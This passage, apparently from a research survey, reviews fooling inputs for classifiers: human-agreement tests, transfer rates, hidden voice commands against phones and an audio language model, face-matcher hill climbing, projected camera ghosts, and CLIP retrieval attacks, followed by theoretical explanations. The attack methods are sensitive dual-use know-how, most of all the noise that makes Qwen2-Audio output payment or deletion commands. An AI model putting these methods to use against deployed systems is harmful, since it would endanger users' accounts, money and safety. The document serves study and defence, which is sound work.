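The correction assumes that people recognise a share r of the images and guess evenly among k options for the rest. Mean agreement A is then r + (1 − r)/k, which gives

r = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the same 48 images, r is 48% when people see two labels but only 8% when they see 48. If this assumption were right, r would be the same in both cases. Most of the agreement in the two-label task therefore can't have come from recognition. People probably noticed a colour or shape that ruled out the one wrong label but would not have ruled out all 47 wrong labels in the other task.

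Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation with ten of the images and four labels for each, so guessing would produce 25% agreement with the network. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared visible features with the image. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". After correction for guessing, agreement was 33% with random labels and 5% with labels that shared visible features.

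Agreement also varied greatly between images. In the test with 48 labels, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while an image labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one. Dujmović and colleagues also chose the most and least convincing of Nguyen's images for the same ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing. A few examples can therefore make a set of fooling images look much more or less recognisable than it is.

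#### Forced choice and free naming

People can be tested by forced choice, where they pick from supplied labels, or by free naming, where they see only the image and say what it shows. Zhou and Firestone concede that people would probably not have named the target classes without the labels. They defend forced choice by arguing that a classifier also has to pick from a fixed list. They add that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one, and that a classifier cannot express this difference.

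This is a reasonable defence for a study of how similar people and networks are. Free naming is the closer test of whether something is a fooling image, because people can beat chance in a forced choice even if nobody would recognise the image without the labels. But people who do no better than chance at picking the right label from among random alternatives are very unlikely to name the class unaided, so forced choice with random alternatives is the harder test for an attacker to pass.

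Computed noise can fool a classifier without people being able to see the target class in it. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the sign of the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the image to the target with more than 99% confidence. They showed 200 people three such images at a time, along with five photographs of a class, and asked which image contained that class. People did no better than chance for either network, and they didn't match any single image to its target class significantly more often than chance.

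Nguyen's evolved static did worse in a test by Zhou and Firestone, where people matched it to the right class 29% of the time, with chance at 12.5%. When Zhou and Firestone looked very closely at these images, they noticed a small object, often near the centre. They used only eight of the images, so the result may not hold for other evolved static, but it shows that an image can look like static at first glance and still give viewers some information about the target. In a test by Dujmović and colleagues, agreement on Nguyen's static for handwritten digits was at chance, so those images gave viewers no such information.

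A tester can combine free labelling with a forced choice. For a later experiment, Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to write three labels of their own for each image, then used the answers to choose the competing labels for a forced choice. The written answers also show whether anyone names the target class unprompted.

#### Borji's pilot

Borji tested people on images from a same-label attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Five people gave 260 usable judgements. They saw one enlarged image at a time, with no time limit, and chose from the ten class names or "cannot tell". Nobody saw the same photograph at two levels of change. Borji mixed in unaltered photographs to check that people were paying attention.

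The "cannot tell" option matters because someone who has to guess among ten classes will be right 10% of the time. At the largest change, a distance of 16, people chose the correct class in about 8% of judgements and "cannot tell" in 83%, while the network still labelled every image correctly. People recognised only 85% of the unaltered photographs, which are small and blurry when enlarged, so it is fairer to measure the drop to about 8% from 85% than from 100%.

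The 8% is one correct judgement out of 12. Borji gives a 95% interval of 0% to 25%, but an exact calculation gives about 0.2% to 38%, and even that is too narrow if several judgements came from the same person. At a distance of 12, two of 23 judgements (about 9%) were correct, which makes low recognition at large changes more believable. People recognised 5% of the control images at the largest change, but the pilot was too small to show whether the computed change hides a picture better or worse than random noise of the same size.

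#### Other models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use another model to check the images instead. Borji used VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers, and a classifier trained only on the outlines in pictures. The table gives the percentage of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that each recognised.

| Distance from the photograph | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
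|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| VGG-11 | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| Outline classifier | 60 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 10.5 |

VGG-11 still recognised nearly half of the images at the largest change, where people recognised almost none. The outline classifier did about as well as people there, but only because both had fallen to about chance. At a distance of 2.5, the outline classifier recognised 40% of the images and people recognised 88%. CLIP also did better than people at large changes, recognising 66% of the images at a distance of 8 and 24% at 16.

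A second network trained on the same photographs may also respond to patterns that people cannot see. If it gives the right label, the tester can't tell whether the picture is still readable or the attack has transferred. The result also depends on which network the attacker used. When Borji computed the images on a small vision transformer and tested them on ResNet-18, ResNet-18 recognised only 12% at the largest change.

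On ImageNet photographs, the judge models' results also differed for the control, which was random noise. VGG-16 recognised 12.5% of the attacked images, only slightly fewer than the 15.5% it recognised with random noise. When the change was larger, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. A tester can use a model's score to help choose which images to show to people, but not as a substitute for their answers.

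Nie and colleagues compared their finished images with the original photographs on a structural similarity index, where identical pictures score 1. The averages were all below 0.01, so the images had changed a great deal. But they used no human viewers, so they did not establish whether people could still recognise anything in the images.

### Transfer to other models

An attempt has succeeded if the image fools the target model, even if no other model accepts it. Whether the image transfers between models matters only when the attacker has to make it using a substitute model.

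Nguyen and colleagues measured transfer between networks for new-label attacks with patterned CPPN images. They trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different random starting weights, evolved 1,000 images on each and showed them to the other. Both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but only 6.1% got that label with at least 99% confidence from both. For two MNIST networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. The transfer rate was higher on ImageNet when only the top label had to match, but higher on MNIST when both networks also had to be at least 99% confident. A transfer rate therefore needs a stated threshold, just as an ordinary success rate does.

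The top label matched less often between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. These figures include matches at any confidence, so the share that would pass a strict threshold is probably much lower.

Plain noise is a useful control here too, because two networks with the same default label would agree on many noise images even if none had been made to fool a classifier. The tester should compare the transfer rate with how often the second network gives plain noise the target label.

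An attacker can also make many images and keep the ones that transfer. From 10,000 evolved images, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks assigned to the same class, with a median confidence of 92.61%. When people chose between the networks' label and three competing labels, they picked the networks' label less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Wide transfer is therefore not a sign that an image shows the target class.

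For same-label attacks, transfer means that a second network also keeps the photograph's correct label. Borji found average rates of about 97% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, tested in only one direction, the rate was about 10% and fell to zero at the largest change. Nie and colleagues also found very little transfer between four ImageNet networks. Their attacks kept the label for 43.5% to 94.4% of photographs on the attacked network, but for no more than 3.8% on any other.

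These rates are not directly comparable with Nguyen's. In a new-label attack on noise, no label is correct, so two networks that agree on a label have made the same mistake. In a same-label attack, the second network may have recognised a picture that is still readable. This probably explains much of the high rate on MNIST, where Borji concludes that the altered digits remained broadly recognisable.

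Borji attributes the fall from MNIST to ImageNet to the growing complexity of the task, but the network designs, the image sizes and the size of the change also differed between the datasets. On CIFAR-10 alone, the rate was 50% for images computed on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG-11, 23% in the other direction, and 13% to 16% for images computed on the small vision transformer. The choice of networks can therefore change the rate by more than the 26-point gap between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet averages.

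## Speech, biometric and camera systems

On an image benchmark, a fooling example only produces a false label, but in a system that acts on the label, the error can cause the system to place a phone call, open someone's account or brake a car. The attacker may also have to get the input through a microphone or camera, which alters it. Researchers have tried to fool speech recognisers, face matchers, road cameras and image search, but only some of their inputs would seem like noise to a person.

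### Sounds that phones take for commands

A speech recogniser cuts sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds, reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe its dominant frequencies, and matches those numbers to the sounds of words. Many different sounds give nearly the same numbers, so an attacker can look for one that produces a chosen transcript but that people cannot understand. The chosen transcript takes the place of the target class.

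In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried this with query access to Google's recogniser on two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. They converted synthetic speech into frequency features and back into sound, adding noise, to remove details that people rely on but the recogniser does not use. They played the resulting sounds from speakers about three metres away, with background noise 15 decibels quieter than the commands. Paid online workers typed what they heard, and four of the researchers judged whether each answer had the right meaning. The table gives the percentage understood. Each figure for the phones comes from 40 trials.

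| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, disguised | Listeners, normal speech | Listeners, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

The disguise worked well for "OK Google" but failed completely for "call 911", which the researchers had thought was unintelligible. They suggest that Americans may easily recognise such a common phrase. The listeners could replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a phone's owner who heard the sound once would probably understand less. But listeners still got more than a fifth of the answers right for the two best-disguised commands, so these sounds are borderline fooling examples.

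Carlini and colleagues did much better with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. They computed a sound from scratch, rather than starting from speech. It matched the right sequence of speech sounds but gave each one about four frames, where a person might take a dozen. Unlike people, Sphinx is fairly insensitive to how long a speech sound lasts. Only one of 377 answers from listeners had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. When listeners heard the computed sound between two spoken phrases, only 24% tried to transcribe it, so most did not take it for speech.

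Sphinx recognised "okay google, take a picture" in 82 of 100 plays of a single sound, under favourable conditions: the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. The figure measures how reliably that one sound worked, not how often the search finds a sound that works. Sounds that worked as files failed through a loudspeaker until the researchers played and recorded candidates during the search. That search took 32 hours for this command and fitted the sound to that loudspeaker.

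*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes earlier attacks as limited by their dependence on particular models, microphones and speakers. Its method needs no access to the model and relies on the signal processing that many recognisers share.

### A newer speech model

Some language models take sound directly as input. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, with white-box access. They computed noise lasting two or four seconds, with a peak of 1% or 10% of the maximum amplitude, to make the model output one of three sentences: "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The model produced the exact sentence in all ten sampled outputs for every combination of sentence, length and amplitude.

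This is a strong result for digital input. An exact sentence is a much harder target than one label out of ten, and plain noise would almost never produce it by accident. But the model only had to output the sentence. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a separate wake-word detector or a password check for payments, and a real assistant might have both. People might also notice the sound despite the limit on its amplitude.

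Random noise did better when the attack did not have to cause a particular error. In another test, Sadasivan and colleagues added noise to ordinary speech and counted the attack as successful if the model became less certain of its transcript than it was for 99% of clean recordings. At the lower amplitude, computed noise succeeded on 15.45% of recordings and random noise of similar size on 5.65%.

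While computing each sound, they shifted it in time, added noise and applied SpecAugment, a standard way of distorting training audio, to prepare it for playback through a loudspeaker. They report that the attacks then worked over the air. Such attacks are usually audible, which *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) treats as the main limit on their use. The paper examines how much making the sound harder to notice reduces the attack's effectiveness.

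### Face matchers that reveal their scores

A face-verification system compares a new picture with the enrolled pictures of one person and accepts it if a similarity score reaches a threshold. Here the target class is that person's account.

In *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* (2009), Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues attacked 200 accounts on a system that reduced each picture from 5,120 pixels to 91 numbers. They submitted sets of 91 numbers straight to the matcher and read the scores. They drew the first sets from a distribution fitted to data from 70 other people. They then kept the highest-scoring sets, drew new ones closer to them, and repeated this until the matcher accepted one.

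The table compares the search with trying other people's faces. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the system accepts at a given threshold.

| False acceptance rate (%) | Genuine attempts rejected (%) | Accounts broken (%) | Average comparisons, search | Average comparisons, other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 99.0 | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 98.5 | 1,068 | 2,000 |
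| 0.01 | 50 | 86.0 | 4,492 | 10,000 |

At the loosest threshold, the search needed only 16% fewer comparisons than trying other people's faces, although trying faces also requires a collection of a thousand or more. At the strictest threshold, the search needed less than half as many comparisons. The 28 accounts it failed to break into at that threshold were of little use to their owners, because the system also rejected the owners' own later photographs.

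The inputs in this attack were always face-like rather than noise, because any set of 91 numbers in this system corresponds to a blend of face-like patterns. The search began with a random synthetic face and ended with one that closely resembled the account holder, at least in the system's reduced version of the picture. The attack therefore gains entry and reveals roughly what the person looks like. Marshall and colleagues list hill climbing, the name for such searches in biometrics, under the theft of private data rather than misclassification.

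The later journal article, *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* (2010), reports that the same method also broke more than 85% of accounts on a second, parts-based matcher. Both systems are much older than the deep networks now common in face recognition, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. They also don't show whether a face matcher would accept static.

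### Light projected into a camera

In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) made a camera record objects that were not there. When bright light enters a lens, some of it reflects between the glass elements and leaves coloured patches, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. If the light comes from a projector, a ghost can carry a pattern.

The researchers pointed a camera designed for automated driving at a blackboard and tried to make a classifier report a chosen traffic sign. They began with no knowledge of the classifier and projected small pictures of real signs. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for the projected pictures and for the same pictures added digitally.

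| Distance from projector (metres) | Added digitally | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 41 |
| 2 | 98 | 36 |
| 3 | 80 | 34 |
| 4 | 36 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 |

The classifier chose among eight signs, and an attempt counted as a success if the target sign was the top label, whatever the confidence. A classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would score 12.5% averaged over the eight targets. The projected pictures therefore achieved almost nothing at four and five metres.

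Computed patterns succeeded far more often. With white-box access to the classifier, and a model of how the projector and camera change colours and brightness, Man and colleagues succeeded every time at one metre. The rate fell only a little with distance, although at five metres the patch had room for just 2 by 2 coloured squares. With a simpler camera and the same optical model, the rate fell from 75% at one metre to 12.5% at four, the rate that would result if the classifier always gave the same answer.

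The finer patterns for traffic signs hinted at the chosen class because they contained parts of the sign, such as two vertical bars for "added lane". Patterns for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes looked random, but the researchers tested these object-creation attacks only in simulation. On ImageNet, reaching a chosen class took a grid of about 15 by 15 squares, which gives the attacker 675 colour values to set. Changing a photograph's label to any other class took only a 3 by 3 grid, or 27 values, and a single colour was enough half the time.

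### One image for many searches

An image-search system built on CLIP ranks its stored pictures by similarity to a typed description. An attacker's image has to score higher than the genuine pictures, but it doesn't have to reach a fixed threshold.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, computed single images that scored highly as matches for many descriptions at once. At each step, their search raised the score of whichever description matched the image worst. A gradient-based search starting from random pixels produced an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, and a plain noise image scored no more than 0.18 for any of them.

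A version for attackers with query access adjusted the 7,056 numbers that control an image decoder. After 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each, or about 558,000 queries, it reached only 0.32 to 0.38, which still matched or beat the paintings.

Another gradient-made image, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes. On average, it also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in each of the 975 untargeted classes. Freiberger and colleagues found the problem in two newer models of the same kind, BLIP and SigLIP, but they made their images by altering a photograph, so the result is weaker evidence about noise.

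Attackers can do even more damage with a picture that looks normal. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered a picture to match the average of 100 sample descriptions, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. One such picture, added to a gallery of 5,000, became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test descriptions, while no unaltered picture was the top result for more than 102. People can still see what the altered picture shows, so it is not a fooling example, but this gives it an advantage over static for an advertiser or a spammer.

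### What changes outside the laboratory

**Light, sound and file handling.** Man and colleagues used a projector outdoors to try to change how a classifier labelled real signs from four metres away. They succeeded 51% of the time at dusk, 42.9% at night and never at noon. The phones that Carlini and colleagues tested did not pick up speech from more than 3.5 metres away. For *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), Nextgov journalists played YouTube recordings of the hidden commands from laptops, and thought this had probably degraded the commands. CLIPMasterPrints are vulnerable to cropping because the pattern that produces their high scores is spread across the whole image.

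**Limits on attempts.** Marshall and colleagues recommend setting a minimum time between queries, capping their number, and returning no more information than the user needs. A one-second delay between comparisons would do little to protect a face matcher, since the average search at Galbally's strictest threshold would still take only 75 minutes. A cap of five attempts a day would extend that to about two and a half years, and withholding scores would prevent the search entirely. These limits don't stop an attacker who can compute the image on a public copy of the model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many search systems use public models such as CLIP.

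**Liveness checks** test whether a living person is in front of the sensor. Galbally's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerabilities and Attack Protection in Security Systems Based on Biometric Recognition*, proposes a fingerprint check based on measures of image quality. The face attack bypassed the camera, so it did not have to pass such a check. An attacker who could not bypass the camera would have to show it thousands of synthetic faces on paper or a screen.

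Man and colleagues cropped each picture to the ghost before classifying it, whereas a car's software would first have to detect that area as an object. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. This memory might help an attacker who creates a false sign, since one detection could persist.

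A user may hear a burst of noise or see static among the search results, but nobody normally watches a driverless car's camera feed. Freiberger and colleagues argue that an attacker can get an image into a search index simply by posting it online for a crawler to collect. Static can then disrupt a service or push unwanted pictures down the rankings, even if every user recognises it as junk.

### Tests on products

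The 2016 phone tests are the clearest demonstration on a deployed product, because ordinary phones and Google's recogniser responded to sounds that most listeners could not understand. The tests do not show how current assistants would respond.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes tests on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri that aimed to protect people's speech from automatic transcription. The researchers played altered recordings from a laptop, and the noisiest ones often produced no output because the assistants could not detect a voice. This result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had not designed the recordings to produce a command.

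Other tests used only part of a product. Man and colleagues projected patterns into a Ring home security camera and changed the label of all six test photographs. However, they counted any wrong label as a success and used a standard ImageNet network to classify the pictures. Zhang and colleagues' tests included an image-search application from Pinecone, a database company, but they filled it with bird photographs from a research dataset.

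None of these researchers reports a real attacker using computed noise against a deployed system. Real attackers made the phishing pages that NIST describes, but they used simple image edits.

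## Why trained classifiers accept so much noise

Ordinary training uses no noise images, so the training labels do not determine how a classifier responds to one. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why the response is so often highly confident. They concern how scores change with pixel values, what training rewards, how networks behave far from the training data, and what information the noise contains.

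### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues think classifiers behave too much like linear functions. In the linear example, 3,072 small changes that matched the weights moved the target's logit about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size typically did. Developers build deep networks from parts that behave linearly because such parts are easier to train, although a deep network as a whole is not linear. The most common of these parts is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

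To check this on a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues added larger and larger multiples of the gradient's sign to an image of a handwritten 4. As the multiple grew, the ten logits changed in nearly straight segments, and each wrong label persisted over a wide range of multiples. The predictions became extreme once the image no longer looked like a digit. Wrong labels that cover wide ranges are easy to produce, which may also help explain why different networks often make the same mistake.

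If linearity is the cause, a classifier doesn't need many layers to accept noise. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 59.8% of plain noise samples, with an average confidence of 70.8% in those cases. A radial basis function (RBF) network made no such errors. Its units respond strongly only to inputs near particular points, so its scores fall with distance from those points instead of growing. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and this one averaged only 60.6% confidence on ordinary digits.

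*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves, for a simple setting, that a classifier can be accurate on most inputs yet vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes, even though random changes almost never alter its answer.

Oversized input values probably caused some of the errors in the plain noise results. The values came from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fell outside the range from 0 to 1 that a digit image can store, and a linear score grows with the size of the input. Salvatore and colleagues dispute the claim that networks are nearly linear. If they were, one large gradient step should work about as well as many small ones, but attacks that take many steps work better.

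### Space that training leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem more to what classifiers learn. A discriminative model learns only p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x, which requires only the boundaries between classes. If fur is enough to separate cats from trucks in the training set, the model classifies everything on the furry side of the boundary as a cat, including images unlike any photograph. The region assigned to a class can therefore be far larger than the part containing training pictures.

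Their evolved images fit this account. Within one run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three breeds of toy dog, but separate runs produced different patterns for the same classes. The classifier therefore accepts many unrelated patterns for each class, as one would expect if each class covers a large region.

A generative model also learns p(x), how probable the picture itself is, so it could in principle reject noise as improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Later evidence is discouraging. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite reports that generative models can assign high density to inputs outside the class they are meant to model. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that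 slightly altering digits raised a generative digit classifier's error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%.

Oversized regions explain why a classifier gives noise a label, but not why it does so with high confidence. A classifier could have the same boundaries and still give every class nearly equal probability wherever it had no training data.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks cannot do this everywhere. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

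Take an input x and multiply all its values by a positive number α. Suppose that no region gives two classes identical weights, which holds for practically any trained network. The theorem states that, for almost every x, there is a class k such that

pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof has four steps:

1. As α grows, αx moves along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
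2. In that last region, the logit of class j is α(vⱼ · x) + aⱼ, where vⱼ holds the weights and aⱼ is the constant.
3. Because the classes have different weights, one class k has the largest value of vₖ · x, apart from exceptional directions that a random draw has no chance of hitting.
4. The lead of class k over class j is α(vₖ · x − vⱼ · x) + aₖ − aⱼ. It grows without limit, so the softmax drives every other probability towards zero.

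For example, suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck in the last region are 0.5α, 0.3α + 2 and 0.1α + 1. At α = 10, cat and dog are tied and each has a probability of about 49%. The probability of cat rises to 98.2% at α = 30 and 99.97% at α = 50. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because halving all the logits only means that α must be about twice as large for the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite for RBF networks, which give each of K classes a probability close to 1/K once an input is far enough from every training point. The proof covers RBF networks trained with the same labels and loss as ordinary classifiers, so discriminative training alone is not enough to cause confident errors on noise, and the form of the network matters too.

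The theorem alone does not cover valid images because, as Hein and colleagues point out, pixel values stop at 1, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the origin. It guarantees high confidence in some class, but not necessarily the attacker's chosen class. It also does not apply to vision transformers, because attention, the operation that relates image patches to one another, is not piecewise linear. SPOOF, the one-value-at-a-time search, still fooled a vision transformer on every class.

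Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the effect remains when pixel values stay within the valid range. They scaled up uniform noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Separately, they made smoothed noise images and searched within 0.3 of each pixel value for the image that gave the network the highest confidence. The table also includes results for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

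| Training data | Median multiplier | Clipped images above 95% confidence (%) | Average top confidence, smoothed noise (%) | Average top confidence after search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7 | 46.3 | 100 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9 | 72.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8 | 61.4 | 100 |

Multiplying by 8.1 pushes every value that started above 0.12 to the maximum, so about 88% of the colour values in a typical clipped CIFAR-10 image are fully bright. The image is mostly white with scattered darker dots, which looks less like static than one might expect. A plain white square would be the natural control, since some networks are already confident about a blank image.

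The search from smoothed noise is better evidence about computed noise. It brought the classifier to full confidence while staying close to its starting point, so distance from the data cannot be the whole reason the classifier accepts such noise. The result fits the linear explanation more closely, because many changes of at most 0.3 were enough.

### Information that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that a classifier relies on patterns that do predict the class but that people can't see or don't use. If so, computed noise may contain real evidence for the target class.

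For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

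A useful feature that fails the robustness test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor fur over a faint pattern that predicts cats equally well.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both faint and useful. Suppose that each of 3,072 values varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that cats shift each value by 0.01 in a fixed pattern of ups and downs, while trucks shift it the opposite way. A single value is almost useless as evidence, but the sum of all the values, with signs that match the cat pattern, averages +30.7 for cats and −30.7 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 13.9. The sign of the sum identifies the class correctly 98.7% of the time. An attacker who moves each value by 0.02 toward the cat pattern, about five brightness levels, turns a typical truck score into a typical cat score.

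To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results on a reduced version of ImageNet in the last column.

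| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, target fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing. With a fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "cat", so anything the new network learns from the visible dog leads to a wrong answer on the test photographs. The 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, must therefore come from the alterations. With random targets, by contrast, a small part of the accuracy might come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened.

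The idea also explains transfer, because separate networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by ordinary adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50.

Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people, and disputes that they are real. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that accompany visible ones from artefacts of a particular dataset. The small patterns might be easier to interpret than they look in a perturbation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the eyesight or mental capacity to use fine patterns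 spread across a whole image, and asks whether we would use them if we could.

The evidence is indirect for noise, because the relabelling test used altered photographs and a network might accept static for a different reason. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that some adversarial examples use no predictive features, since another researcher built examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

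### Measuring how far a class extends

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the region that Nguyen and colleagues had described. For each class, they considered the set of all valid images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by running gradient ascent from uniform noise, then estimated its dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along their D principal directions, where D is the number of values in an image:

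PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a dataset's dimension from the distances between each sample and its closest and second-closest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In a set of dimension d, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. In high dimensions the method needs impossibly many samples and underestimates the dimension, so its larger results are lower bounds.

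| Network and images | Values per image | PR, accepted images | Neighbour estimate, accepted images | PR, photographs | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
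| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | none given | about 20 | none given |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 | about 24 |

The thresholds were 0.6 similarity for CLIP and 80% confidence for ImageNet. The CLIP estimates for the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" were statistically indistinguishable from those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". No photographs match the string, so there is no natural set to compare it with.

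Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially more images of each class than people would. The ten CIFAR-10 sets are disjoint, because a network can't give two classes more than 90% confidence on the same image, so on average each set can occupy at most a tenth of the space. The paper's statement that a 3,060-dimensional set "fills up nearly all of image space" therefore can't be true of volume. The sets can still come close to almost every point, which is what matters for an attacker. A set's volume can be estimated directly, since it equals the share of uniform noise images that the network accepts as that class.

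### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a set as an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. In each direction that the ellipsoid lacks, the image has to cover that difference. In the directions that the ellipsoid has, the image moves only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge, which the last term approximates.

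For a 20-dimensional set in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the first term is 3,052/6 = 508.7. The second is zero if R is at least 1.83, so the total is about 509. The corresponding figure for two unrelated noise images is 512, so reaching such a set from noise would mean replacing almost the whole image.

For a 3,060-dimensional set, the first term is only 2, so the result depends mainly on the last term, which is less reliable. Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30 and found a squared distance of about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. For the same radii, the formula gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes. Both figures are far below 509.

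Measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 networks follow the same trend. The squared distance from noise to the set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. That is above the formula's maximum of 512, but the search finds an image in the set that is not necessarily the nearest, so the measured distances are upper limits.

### Whether the starting noise inflates the estimate

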